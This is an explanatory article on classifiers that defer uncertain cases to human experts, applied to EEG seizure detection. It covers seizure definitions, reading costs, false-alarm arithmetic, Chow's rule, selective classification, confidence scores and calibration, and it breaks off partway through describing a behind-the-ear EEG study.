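# Learning to Defer: Classifiers That Pass Uncertain Cases to Humans, and Their Use in Seizure Detection

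## Seizures, EEG and classifiers that can decline to decide

Learning to defer is a machine learning approach in which a classifier decides some cases itself and passes the others to a human expert. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "seizure" or "no seizure". An ordinary classifier must choose one of these categories every time, even when the input is poor, while a classifier that can defer has an additional output that refers the case to a person. It is difficult to choose which cases to defer, because the expert saves no time if the classifier defers too many, and the classifier's errors go unchecked if it defers the wrong ones.

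Detecting epileptic seizures in brain recordings is a natural place to study deferral. The recordings run for days, seizures take up very little of that time, few people can read the recordings well, and a missed seizure can do harm.

### What a seizure is and what an EEG records

A seizure is a passing episode of signs or symptoms caused by abnormal, excessive or synchronous activity of neurons in the brain. *Utility and rationale for continuous EEG monitoring* (Bitar, Khan and Rosenthal, 2024) uses this definition and gives the durations at which a seizure becomes an emergency. Most seizures stop by themselves within about two minutes. Convulsions that last five minutes are called status epilepticus, and after about thirty minutes lasting damage to neurons becomes likely. For seizures without convulsions, the thresholds are ten minutes and, less certainly, an hour. Epilepsy is the tendency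 to have seizures without an immediate provocation.

The international classification, which Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues (2025) updated in *Updated classification of epileptic seizures*, sorts seizures into focal, generalized, unknown whether focal or generalized, and unclassified. It deliberately excludes seizures in newborns and events visible only on a brain recording. A detector that works from the recording alone therefore needs an electrical definition. The usual one, as Bitar and colleagues give it, requires either epileptic discharges repeating more than 2.5 times a second for at least ten seconds, or any pattern that lasts ten seconds and clearly evolves. A pattern evolves if its frequency, shape or location changes at least twice in the same direction. Some patterns in very ill patients don't meet this definition but still look suspicious, and neurologists place them on an "ictal-interictal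 continuum" between seizure and non-seizure. Some cases are therefore hard for a detector to classify because the boundary between seizure and non-seizure is itself unclear.

An electroencephalogram, or EEG, records the small voltages that large groups of neurons produce together, usually through about 20 electrodes at standard positions on the scalp. *Clinical translation of machine learning algorithms for seizure detection in scalp electroencephalography* (Moutonnet, White and colleagues, 2024) puts the signal at 10 to 100 microvolts, sampled 256 to 512 times a second. A blink can produce several hundred microvolts, and chewing, sweat at the electrodes and mains current also distort the recording. A convulsion shakes the electrodes so much that a detector may learn to recognise the shaking instead of the brain activity. Some seizures that start deep in the brain never appear in a scalp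 recording, so neither a classifier nor a human can detect them from it.

Hospitals record EEG in several settings. In intensive care, they use it to find seizures that can't be seen by watching the patient. *Duration of EEG monitoring needed to ensure a low risk of seizure* (Krishnamurthy, Philibert-Rosas and colleagues, 2026) cites seizure detection rates of 12–27% among critically ill adults on continuous EEG, and most of the patients with seizures show no obvious outward sign. Once a seizure has been detected, current practice is to keep recording for at least another 24 hours.

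The same problem is worse in newborns, whose seizures produce subtle signs or none, as Soul, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Updated recommendations for the design of therapeutic trials for neonatal seizures*. Bedside staff miss seizures and also suspect them where there are none. *Technical standards for recording and interpretation of neonatal electroencephalogram in clinical practice* summarises a study of 51 newborns in which, of the seizures on the EEG, 34% came with visible signs and staff recognised 9%. In *The Frequency of Clinical Seizures in Paroxysmal Events*, simultaneous video and EEG confirmed only 63 of 309 episodes that staff suspected of being seizures. These errors affect treatment. *Characterisation of neonatal seizures and their treatment using continuous EEG monitoring* found that 27 newborns received anti-seizure drugs during monitoring that showed no seizures.

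Epilepsy wards admit patients for several days of combined video and EEG recording to settle a diagnosis or plan surgery. Home recording lasts longer and uses fewer electrodes, placed behind the ear or under the skin. *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography* (Viana, Duun‐Henriksen and colleagues, 2025), the longest study of recording under the skin, followed ten patients and collected 71,984 hours of signal. The longest follow-up lasted about 15 months or more.

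### The cost of reading, and the trouble with diaries

A neurologist or an EEG technician usually reads the recording, paging through the traces 10 to 15 seconds at a time. Reading a 24-hour recording takes one to two hours, according to *Classification with a Deferral Option and Low-Trust Filtering for Automated Seizure Detection* (Becker, Vandecasteele and colleagues, 2021). That figure comes from common experience, and measured times are shorter. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* reviews a study of 118 intensive-care patients in which reading 24 hours of raw EEG took 38 minutes on average, with a wide spread. It took 44 minutes when the recording contained seizures, according to *Automated Long-Term EEG Review*. Patients in intensive care often lie still, which probably makes their recordings quicker to read than those of people walking about at home.

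The 71,984 hours of signal from Viana's ten patients come to about 3,000 days. Even at the lower figure of 38 minutes per day of signal, one person would need about 1,900 hours, roughly a working year, to read it all. At two hours per day of signal, it would take 6,000 hours.

In the intensive-care comparison, a display that compresses the EEG into a colour-coded picture of its frequencies cut the average reading time from 38 minutes to 8, but readers who used it found only 87.3% of the seizures. Automated detection cut the time to between 9 and 15 minutes in *Automated Long-Term EEG Review*, an experiment that set time limits for its readers.

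Hospitals also ration EEG monitoring because too few people can interpret it, Moutonnet and colleagues write. Bitar and colleagues cite a Canadian survey in which 63% of the intensive-care patients who met the criteria for continuous EEG did not get it. Researchers still dispute whether more monitoring would improve outcomes, as *Continuous Versus Routine EEG in Critically Ill Patients Without Primary Neurologic Condition* acknowledges, so the case for cheaper EEG reading does not rest on proven gains in survival.

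Asking patients to count their own seizures would be far cheaper, but the counts are inaccurate. *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)* (McWilliam, Viana and colleagues, 2025) cites hospital studies in which patients failed to report 44–56% of their seizures, using video and EEG as the reference. Patients miss seizures because they sleep through them, forget them when the seizure disturbs their memory, lose count during a cluster, or neglect the diary. According to *High precision in epileptic seizure self-reporting with an app diary*, one third of people with epilepsy keep no record at all.

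Home recordings agree with the hospital figures. Of the 754 seizures that Viana and colleagues recorded, 52% were missing from the diaries, and 27% of the diary entries matched no identifiable seizure on the EEG. Most of those unmatched entries described seizures with preserved awareness. Some may have been real, because a two-channel recording can miss a small seizure. Agreement between diary and EEG ranged from almost none in some patients to almost perfect in others. *Current norms and practices in using a seizure diary for managing epilepsy* lists three studies that judged self-reports reliable, but one of them compared patients' reports with their caregivers', which tests whether the reports agree more than whether they are accurate. Doctors rely on these self-reported counts to adjust drugs, and trials rely on them to judge whether drugs work.

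### How a detector works

*Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025) evaluates 28 automatic detectors and describes the usual steps. Most detectors first filter out frequencies that carry mainly noise, then cut the signal into short segments that the model classifies one at a time. Segments last from a few seconds to a few minutes, though most published detectors use segments under 10 seconds. Neighbouring segments often overlap.

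The model computes a score for each segment, with higher scores for segments that look more like a seizure. Older models compute the score from features an engineer has chosen, such as the power in each frequency band. Many newer ones are neural networks that take the signal itself as input. The detector marks a segment positive if its score is above a threshold.

The last step turns positive segments into events. Detectors smooth the scores over time, join detections that lie close together and discard very short ones. For example, the detector in the behind-the-ear study by Becker and colleagues classifies 2-second segments and raises a seizure flag over 10 seconds only if more than 7 out of 10 consecutive segments are positive, so a single burst of muscle noise has little effect. This step also restores some of the context lost when the recording was cut into segments. Human readers use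 that context too, and often look at several pages before deciding.

The threshold governs a trade. Lowering it catches more seizures and produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Three measures describe where a detector stands:

- Detection sensitivity is the share of seizure events that the detector finds. With TP for seizures found and FN for seizures missed, it equals TP / (TP + FN).
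- Specificity is the share of seizure-free segments that the detector correctly leaves unmarked. With TN for those segments and FP for seizure-free segments marked by mistake, it equals TN / (TN + FP).
- The false detection rate is the number of false seizure detections per hour or per 24 hours of recording.

Specificity needs a countable set of negatives, and a continuous recording supplies one only after somebody has cut it into segments. The false detection rate avoids that choice, and it tells a reader directly how many interruptions to expect. (Sensitivity, too, has a per-segment version, and how to match detections with events takes scoring rules of its own.)

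### Why 99% specificity still means mostly false alarms

How useful a specificity of 99% is in practice depends on how rare seizures are. In *Deep Learning Models for Automatic Seizure Detection in Epilepsy*, Krishnan and Alexopoulos report the performance of a 2019 model on 38 patients from the Cleveland Clinic's epilepsy ward. The model classified 96-second segments, and a day contains 900 of them. It detected 47% of the seizure segments at a threshold that gave 99% specificity, and 64% at 97% specificity.

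Suppose a patient has two seizures a day, each inside one segment. That leaves 898 segments without a seizure. At 99% specificity, the model wrongly marks 1% of these, about nine, as seizures. It finds an average of 0.94 of the two real seizures.

| Specificity | Sensitivity | Seizures found per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 47% | 0.94 | 9.0 | 9.5% |
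| 97% | 64% | 1.28 | 26.9 | 4.5% |

Moving to the lower threshold finds one more seizure every three days and costs about 18 extra false alarms a day. In general, if a fraction π of segments contain a seizure, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates. For a patient with one seizure in ten days, the same model at 99% specificity would raise about 190 false alarms for each seizure it found. Merging neighbouring detections would lower the count somewhat, because false alarms tend to come in runs, but false alarms would still far outnumber detected seizures. Plain accuracy is useless here because seizures are so rare. A detector that never marked anything would be right on 898 of the 900 segments, or 99.8%.

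Newer detectors have the same problem. Dan and colleagues tested their 28 on 4,360 hours of recordings from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy centre. The recordings contained 398 seizures, and the developers had seen none of them. The winner, which had the best balance of sensitivity and precision, found 37% of the seizures with 1.34 false detections a day, and 29% of its detections were real. The top five found 30% to 58% of the seizures and made up to 14 false detections a day. These sensitivities are well below the median of 81.4% that McWilliam and colleagues cite from earlier literature. Much of the gap probably comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on, such as new patients or equipment. A detector this inaccurate cannot replace a person reading the EEG, but it might still help them decide where to look.

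### Deferral as a third option

A detector with a single threshold treats a segment that scores just below it the same as one that looks nothing like a seizure. Deferral separates these cases, most simply by using two thresholds. The detector records "no seizure" below the lower threshold and "seizure" above the upper one, and sends the segments in between to the human reader. More generally, the system gives each case a confidence score, which ranks predictions from least to most reliable, and defers the lowest-ranked cases. The deferral rate is the share of the data sent to the reader, and the coverage is the share the model decides itself.

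Some evidence suggests that people and detectors make different mistakes, which makes sharing the work attractive. *Noninvasive mobile EEG as a tool for seizure monitoring and management* reports a test with four small scalp sensors. Epilepsy specialists working alone found 61% of focal seizures and raised one false alarm in about three weeks of recording. The algorithm alone found 90%, with about two false alarms a day.

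Clinics commonly use a kind of deferral already, in which the detector marks everything suspicious and a person checks the marks. McWilliam and colleagues plan their trial this way, with technicians removing false detections before the treating doctor sees the results. This check catches only false alarms, because nobody reads the unmarked parts of the recording, where any missed seizures would be. To guard against such misses, Viana and colleagues had their readers review the marked events, the hours around each diary entry and a random 10% of the recording, and they planned to have everything read if the detector's sensitivity was below 80%. A deferral rule is meant to do the same job with less reading, by picking out the unmarked stretches most likely to contain a seizure.

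Deferral is easy to confuse with abstention, which older papers call rejection. A classifier that abstains declines to decide, and nobody else need decide either. A home device that discards an hour of signal because an electrode came loose has abstained. If it sends that hour to a neurologist who must then say whether it contains a seizure, it has deferred. The distinction changes what counts as success. For abstention it is enough to know the coverage and the error rate on the cases the classifier kept. With deferral the reader's errors belong to the result as well. If *d* is the deferral rate, then

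total error rate = (1 − *d*) × model's error rate on the cases it keeps + *d* × reader's error rate on the cases it defers.

Deferring to a reader who does no better than the model on the deferred cases adds work without reducing errors, however uncertain the model was. Readers disagree about what counts as a seizure, so the second term is rarely zero.

The deadline for a decision also matters. In offline review, the recording is finished and the aim is a correct count or a diagnosis. The system can rank every segment before it defers any, the reader can look at what came before and after, and a few hours' delay does no harm. A live alarm has only the signal so far. Its threshold must be set beforehand, because the number of doubtful segments still to come is unknown. It also needs a reader who is available at that moment, and neonatal units often lack one at night. With status epilepticus,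 damage may begin within half an hour to an hour, so a doubtful segment that waits until morning is in effect a missed seizure. Results from offline review are therefore weak evidence of whether the same rule would be safe at the bedside.

Researchers and clinicians disagree about whether and when a classifier should defer to a human reader, and four views stand out. The first is that it should defer when its own confidence is low. The second is that the deferral rule should also learn from the reader's errors, so that a case goes to the reader only when the reader is likely to do better than the model. The third is that the deferral threshold should come with a statistical guarantee that the rate of missed seizures stays below a limit fixed in advance, provided certain assumptions about the data hold. The fourth is that a human should read either every recording or none, with no case-by-case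 deferral.

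## The first view: defer when the model's confidence is low

The simplest way to build a classifier that defers is to train the most accurate model possible and send the reader the cases on which its confidence is lowest. Developers need only labelled recordings, not data on how well readers perform. They can add deferral to an existing detector, and a hospital with one technician on the night shift can lower the deferral rate without retraining the model.

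This rule also has a mathematical justification, since no other rule has a lower expected loss if the model's probabilities are correct and every deferral carries the same penalty. Some methods train the classifier and its selection rule together, but *Towards Better Selective Classification* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that their gains come mainly from a better-trained classifier, as Song, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *COVER*. This suggests that improving the classifier itself helps most.

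### Chow's rule

The theory began with machines that read printed characters. In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation studied how to recognise digits printed in magnetic ink on documents such as cheques, where worn printing and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous. In the method Chow's paper describes, which Agrawala (1977) reprints in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, the machine can abstain. The designer assigns a penalty to each outcome, highest for a misreading, lower for an abstention and lowest for a correct reading. For each incoming signal, the machine computes the expected penalty of every answer, including abstention, and chooses the answer with the lowest. VisionBib's *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, an annotated bibliography, lists the paper as the first use of rejection (abstention) in classification.

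The best-known version sets the cost of any error at 1, the cost of a correct decision at 0 and the cost of abstaining at *c*. Suppose the most probable class has probability p_max. Choosing that class is wrong with probability 1 − p_max, so its expected cost is also 1 − p_max. Abstaining costs *c* whatever the truth is. The classifier should therefore decide if

p_max ≥ 1 − *c*

and abstain otherwise. This is Chow's rule. With two classes p_max is never below 0.5, so abstaining is worthwhile only if *c* is below 0.5. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, use *c* = 0.2 as an example. The classifier answers "positive" if the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between.

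Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), relates the error rate to the abstention rate. A case at the threshold has a probability *c* of being decided wrongly. If *c* is 0.2, a slightly stricter threshold that sets aside ten more cases prevents about two errors. Adding up these changes as the threshold varies gives the error rate from the abstention rates, without labelled data, provided the probabilities are correct.

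### Unequal costs

Seizure detection needs a version with two error costs, because a missed seizure usually does more harm than a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that a segment contains a seizure. The detector has three options:

- Recording "no seizure" is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C_miss.
- Recording "seizure" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false-alarm.
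- Deferring costs C_review, if the reader then always gets the answer right. (The second view drops this assumption.)

Deferring is the cheapest option if C_review is smaller than both of the other costs. Solving each inequality for *p* gives the band in which the detector should defer:

C_review / C_miss < *p* < 1 − C_review / C_false-alarm.

If review costs so much relative to errors that the two ends of the band cross, the band is empty and the detector should never defer. Setting both error costs to 1 gives Chow's rule, with a band from *c* to 1 − *c*.

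Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a review, 100 to a missed seizure and 5 to a false alarm. The band then runs from 1/100 = 0.01 to 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. The table shows the expected losses at a few values of *p*.

| Probability of seizure | Record "no seizure" | Record "seizure" | Defer | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 | Record "no seizure" |
| 0.02 | 2 | 4.90 | 1 | Defer |
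| 0.05 | 5 | 4.75 | 1 | Defer |
| 0.50 | 50 | 2.50 | 1 | Defer |
| 0.85 | 85 | 0.75 | 1 | Record "seizure" |

The band is lopsided because missing a seizure is worse than raising a false alarm. The detector may dismiss a segment only when it is more than 99% sure that there is no seizure, but it may mark one when it is 80% sure that there is. It therefore sends a segment with *p* = 0.02 to the reader, despite being 98% sure that there is no seizure, but marks a segment with *p* = 0.85 itself. Sorting segments by p_max would defer the second before the first. When the two errors have unequal costs, the detector should first defer the segments with the highest expected cost.

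Deferral is most valuable for segments that probably contain no seizure but might, rather than for those at *p* = 0.5. Without the option to defer, the detector would switch from "no seizure" to "seizure" at *p* = 5/105, or about 0.048, where the two answers have equal expected costs. The expected cost of its best guess is highest there, at 4.76, compared with 2.50 at *p* = 0.5.

The amount of reading this band creates depends on how rare seizures are. The patient in the earlier example has two seizures in a day of 900 segments, each 96 seconds long. If the probabilities are correct, they add up to about two over the day, so at most 200 segments can have a *p* of 0.01 or more, which limits the deferral rate to about 22%. Few segments will reach the upper end of the band, because the evidence in a segment must favour a seizure by a factor of about 1,800 to raise *p* from 2 in 900 to 0.80.

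The result depends heavily on the assumed costs. If reading 900 segments takes 38 minutes, the average in the intensive-care study, one segment takes about 2.5 seconds. A cost ratio of 100 then treats a missed seizure as equivalent to about four minutes of reading. Isolated segments take longer to read, but most hospitals would probably still set a higher ratio. At a ratio of 1,000, the lower threshold falls to 0.001, less than half the average segment's probability of 0.0022. The detector would then save work only if it could assign most segments probabilities well below that average, and those probabilities would have to be accurate at very small values.

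A developer can also choose the two thresholds from a detector's measured ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Tortorella proposed this approach, and *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) connects it with a generalised form of Chow's rule.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only for the true probabilities, and a real model supplies estimates. Suppose a segment's true *p* is 0.03 and the model's estimate is 0.005. With the costs above, the detector records "no seizure" at an expected cost of 3, when deferring would have cost 1. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give two common reasons for bad estimates: the model has the wrong form for the data, or it is very flexible, as deep neural networks are. (A later section looks at how overconfident seizure detectors are in practice.)

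In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probabilities are inaccurate. They proposed a separate threshold for each class instead of a single threshold on p_max, and reported that this worked better on remote-sensing images.

Separate thresholds help because a model's confidence can be less accurate for one class than for another. A detector trained on very few seizures might greatly underestimate the probability of seizure in segments that contain one, yet be reliable when it confidently answers "seizure". The developer could then require 99.9% confidence for "no seizure" and only 70% for "seizure", choosing both thresholds by testing different values on labelled recordings.

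With two classes, some pair of thresholds reproduces the optimal rule if the model ranks the segments correctly, even if it distorts the probabilities. But if the model gives a segment with a true *p* of 0.03 a lower score than one with a true *p* of 0.001, no pair of thresholds can defer the riskier segment and dismiss the safer one. Tuning the lower threshold also takes many recorded seizures, because only seizures with low scores show where it should be.

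Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid estimating probabilities. They point out that with *c* = 0.2, the classifier outputs "positive" whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96. The decision depends only on which side of each threshold *p* lies, and an ordinary classifier can learn that if its training penalises the two kinds of error unequally. They prove that two such classifiers, one for each threshold, reproduce Chow's rule. By the same reasoning, a seizure detector with a deferral band from 0.01 to 0.80 would need one classifier that penalises misses 99 times as heavily as false alarms, and another that penalises false alarms four times as heavily as misses. It would defer when only the first classifier predicts a seizure. The drawback is that a hospital has to retrain both classifiers whenever it changes the penalties.

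### Fixing the coverage or the error rate instead of a cost

*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) identifies the main difficulty with Chow's approach as the fact that the cost of an error and the cost of abstaining are often in different units. Many hospitals, for example, could not say how many hours of reading time are equivalent to one missed seizure. A hospital is more likely to know how many hours of EEG its staff can read, or what error rate it would accept.

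Selective classification uses a confidence score to choose which cases to defer. Its two measures are coverage, the share of cases the classifier decides itself, and selective risk, the average loss on those cases. The designer can set a minimum coverage and minimize the selective risk, or set a maximum selective risk and maximize the coverage.

Franc and colleagues prove that both versions lead to the same kind of rule as a fixed cost. The classifier picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and keeps the case if that loss is below a threshold. For cases exactly at the threshold, it may have to choose at random whether to keep them in order to meet the target exactly. Suppose ten segments have error probabilities of 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 45%. A hospital that wants 60% coverage should let the classifier decide the first six. So should a hospital that wants an error rate of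 at most 5%, because the first six average exactly 5% and adding the seventh would raise the average to 7.1%. Chow's rule gives the same answer for any *c* between 0.15 and 0.20. The classifier can keep the sixth segment despite its 15% chance of error because the 5% limit applies only to the average.

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) gave an algorithm for the ideal situation in which a selective classifier can avoid all errors on the cases it keeps. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) started with a trained network and any confidence score, then used labelled data to find a threshold that keeps the selective risk below a chosen limit with high probability. The third view builds on guarantees of this kind. Researchers usually compare methods with a risk-coverage curve, which plots the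 selective risk at every coverage. The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all coverages.

For seizures, the plain error rate is a poor loss for the same reason that accuracy is a poor measure. A hospital that limited the error rate to 5% would let the Cleveland Clinic model decide every segment, although at 99% specificity that model misses more than half of the seizure segments. The theorem holds for other losses too, so the designer can set separate losses for a miss (C_miss) and a false alarm (C_false-alarm). The expected loss of a segment is then the smaller of *p* × C_miss and (1 − *p*) × C_false-alarm.

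### How each confidence score is computed

Every version of the rule needs a number by which to sort the cases. For neural networks, the usual choice is the softmax probability. The last layer of a network produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)].

The largest p_k is the confidence score. If the logits for "seizure" and "no seizure" are 1 and 5, the network assigns "no seizure" a probability of 0.982. Some researchers instead use the gap between the two largest probabilities, or the entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. With two classes, all three scores rank cases in the same order of confidence.

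Temperature scaling corrects softmax probabilities that are too extreme. It divides all logits by a single number *T* before applying the softmax. With *T* = 2, the logits 1 and 5 become 0.5 and 2.5, and the probability of "no seizure" falls from 0.982 to 0.881. Developers choose the *T* that makes the observed labels most probable on data held out from training. The predicted class never changes, because the largest logit stays the largest.

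A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, does not output probabilities. It places a boundary between two classes, as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. If the boundary is w·x + b = 0, the sign of w·x + b gives the predicted class of a case x, and the distance from x to the boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, serves as the confidence score. For a curved boundary, the distance is measured in a transformed space. Fitting an S-shaped curve to labelled examples converts the distance into a probability. But a segment unlike anything in the training data, such as one recorded through a loose electrode, may lie far from the boundary and so receive high confidence.

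Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles both average the probabilities from several predictions for the same segment. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. The units normally all stay on when the network is in use, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching them off at random and runs the segment through the network perhaps 50 times. An ensemble consists of several complete networks, often five or ten, each trained from a different random starting point. Networks that agree on familiar data often disagree on unfamiliar data, which pulls the average towards the middle and lowers the confidence. An ensemble of five takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network but many runs per segment.

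The trust score, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018), ignores the model's probabilities and uses only its predicted class. The method first discards training examples that lie far from others of their own class. It then measures the distance from the new case to the nearest remaining example of each class, and computes

trust score = distance to the nearest example of another class / distance to the nearest example of the predicted class.

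When a detector marks a segment "no seizure", the trust score is the distance to the nearest seizure example divided by the distance to the nearest seizure-free one. Distances of 6 and 2 give a score of 3. Distances of 2 and 4 give a score of 0.5, which means the segment is closer to a seizure example, contrary to the detector's label. A segment far from all the examples has two large, similar distances, so its score is near 1. The developer has to decide where to measure these distances, for instance between hand-chosen features or between the outputs of one of the network's inner layers, and the score's reliability depends on that choice. The score also requires enough seizure examples to cover the forms that seizures take.

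### Ranking and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 3% of the segments to which a well-calibrated detector assigns *p* = 0.03 contain a seizure. Calibration is different from good ranking, which means that the model is wrong more often on cases where its confidence is lower.

A model can have either property without the other. For the patient with two seizures in 900 segments, a model that assigned every segment a probability of 0.0022 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing what to defer. If we squared all the probabilities from a well-calibrated model that separates the segments well, the segments would stay in the same order of *p*, so an adjusted threshold could still pick out the same groups. But a segment with a true probability of 0.03 would now have a stated probability of 0.0009, which is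 below the original threshold of 0.01, so the detector would dismiss it.

Song and colleagues conclude that recalibrating a confidence score with any strictly increasing function leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so thresholds can select only the same sets of cases as before. In a two-class problem, temperature scaling therefore does not improve the risk-coverage curve. With three or more classes it can change the order slightly, because its effect on the largest probability depends on the other logits.

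Whether the model needs good calibration or only a good ranking depends on how the hospital sets the threshold. If it calculates the thresholds from costs, the probabilities must be well calibrated near those thresholds. If it fixes the coverage, only the ranking matters. If it fixes the error rate, it needs a good ranking and some labelled data to find the threshold.

When costs are unequal, sorting segments by expected cost gives a different order from sorting them by *p*. With the costs used above, a segment with *p* = 0.03 has an expected cost of 3 and a segment with *p* = 0.60 has an expected cost of 2, so the reader should see the first one sooner. Squaring changes the stated probabilities to 0.0009 and 0.36 and the computed costs to 0.09 and 3.2, which reverses the order. A detector that sorts segments by expected cost therefore needs good calibration as well, but one that uses two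 thresholds on *p*, each tuned on labelled data, does not.

### Which score ranks cases best

There are several ways to combine an ensemble's probabilities for a case into one measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) divides total uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which comes from randomness in the data and would remain however much the model learned, and an epistemic part, which comes from the model's limited knowledge. Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives the first class a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.2. The average is 0.55, so the total uncertainty, the estimated chance that the combined answer is wrong, is 0.45. The networks' own uncertainties are 0.1 and 0.2. Their average, 0.15, is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.30 is epistemic. If both networks had given 0.55, the total would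 again be 0.45, but all of it would be aleatoric.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier prove that total uncertainty is the right measure for choosing which cases to set aside, as long as it is based on the same loss used to evaluate the results. Their proof takes the average loss on the kept cases and averages it again over all coverages. Cases kept first are included at more coverages, so their losses count more, and the overall average is lowest when cases are kept in order of expected loss, from smallest to largest. An experiment on forest-cover data with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, agreed with the proof. Matching the loss helped most when the goal was a low error rate.

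Epistemic uncertainty based on the logarithmic loss was best at recognising unfamiliar data, although a different measure was best at ranking errors. The researchers trained networks on one set of photographs, then added photographs of a different kind for testing. With an ensemble, the logarithmic measure gave an unfamiliar image a higher score than a familiar one 86% of the time on one pair of datasets, compared with 76% for the version based on the error rate. A hospital may therefore need a separate score to tell whether a new patient's EEG resembles the training data.

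The paper leaves unequal losses and rare classes to future work, and seizure detection involves both. The sorting argument should carry over, because it depends only on the expected loss of each case. It is much less certain that a model can estimate that loss well enough when seizures make up a fraction of a percent of the data.

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (November 2026) ran a broader comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured how accuracy rose as each method set aside more of its uncertain cases, and averaged the results over three runs. Only methods that used ensembles beat a single ordinary network, and how they built the ensemble mattered more than how they represented uncertainty. Evidential networks, which are trained to output an uncertainty estimate in a single run, did consistently worse than the ordinary network. On unfamiliar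 images, deep ensembles clearly outperformed the single network. The results favour starting with plain softmax and moving to an ensemble if the gain justifies the extra computation, though sorting photographs into a thousand classes is very different from detecting rare seizures in EEG.

The closest EEG evidence concerns sleep. Song and colleagues (October 2026) used overnight recordings from 20 people, cut into 42,308 segments of 30 seconds. A neural network classified each segment as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three depths of non-REM sleep (N1 to N3). The researchers left the network's answers unchanged and compared ways of choosing which to accept, aiming for at most 5% errors among the accepted answers. In each round, they developed the score for accepting answers on 15 people, set the threshold on four others and tested on the remaining person. They repeated this until they had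 tested on everyone.

With softmax probability, the system accepted 31.5% of the segments. The researchers trained a second, simple model to predict when the network would be wrong. Its inputs were 37 numbers summarising the network's probabilities, those from a random forest that used hand-chosen EEG features, and the disagreement between the two. This learned error score raised coverage, the share of segments accepted, to 48.8%, and further training aimed directly at coverage raised it to 50.4%. The observed error rates stayed between 3.9% and 4.5%.

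Part of a gain like this could come from where each threshold fell, so the researchers also made every method accept the same number of segments from each person, 20,639 in all. The accepted segments then included 1,467 errors with softmax and 867 with the learned score. A score learned from the network's own outputs, without the random forest, gave 1,198 errors. Disagreement between the two models was a poor guide by itself, with 2,284 errors, because either model may be wrong. The extra training aimed at coverage gave 890 errors, so it made little difference to the ranking at equal numbers.

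So a network's largest probability leaves out much of the available information about its errors, and a second model that processes the signal differently can supply some of it. The learned score still contains no information about the human reader, so it improves the first view without changing its principle. The study was small, with one network design and one group of 20 people, and the researchers added the coverage training after their planned analysis had missed its criterion for success. The system set segments aside for a larger model that the researchers have not yet built, so the study measured abstention rather than deferral to a human.

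The system's results varied by sleep stage. In the version with the highest coverage, accepted answers were at least 97% correct for segments that were truly wakefulness, N2 or N3. But the system accepted only 19 of the network's 831 correct answers for N1, the light sleep that human scorers also find hard to identify. Segments that were truly N1 or REM accounted for 525 of the 982 errors it accepted. The average error rate was below 5% despite poor results on the hardest stages, and a seizure detector that defers based on average error could fail on seizures in the same way.

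## A test on behind-the-ear EEG: deferring segments and filtering out untrusted ones

Becker and colleagues applied the first view to seizures in 2021. For each of two trained detectors, they deferred the stretches of EEG on which it was least confident to a human reader, to see how much the reader must review for the reader and detector together to miss almost no seizures. In the same paper they tried low-trust filtering, which drops the least trusted short segments instead of showing them to a person. The detector then combines the remaining segments into a decision.

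### The recordings and the two detectors

The recordings came from people with drug-resistant epilepsy whom the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, was assessing for surgery. Besides the standard scalp electrodes, they wore four electrodes behind the ears, where a home device could also record. A neurologist marked the seizures using the full EEG and video, but the detectors received only the behind-the-ear signal. The data include about 220 days of EEG from 54 patients, 42 of whom had seizures. There were 114 seizures in total, or roughly one every two days of recording.

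Both detectors are support vector machines that classify 2-second segments, each overlapping the next by one second, from 67 features such as the power in different frequency bands. They differ in their training examples:

- The clear-pattern detector learned from 10 seconds of obvious seizure activity in each seizure. It found 64.1% of seizures, with 2.9 false detections per 24 hours.
- The whole-seizure detector learned from every seizure in full, including any parts where the pattern is faint or muscle noise covers it. It found 83.0%, with 17.2 false detections per 24 hours.

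These figures are averages over patients, and results varied widely among them. In the median patient the clear-pattern detector found every seizure, and in some patients it found none. Its false detection rate ranged from 0 to 31.5 per 24 hours, and the whole-seizure detector's went up to 98.2. Many patients had only a few seizures, so one missed seizure can change a patient's sensitivity a lot.

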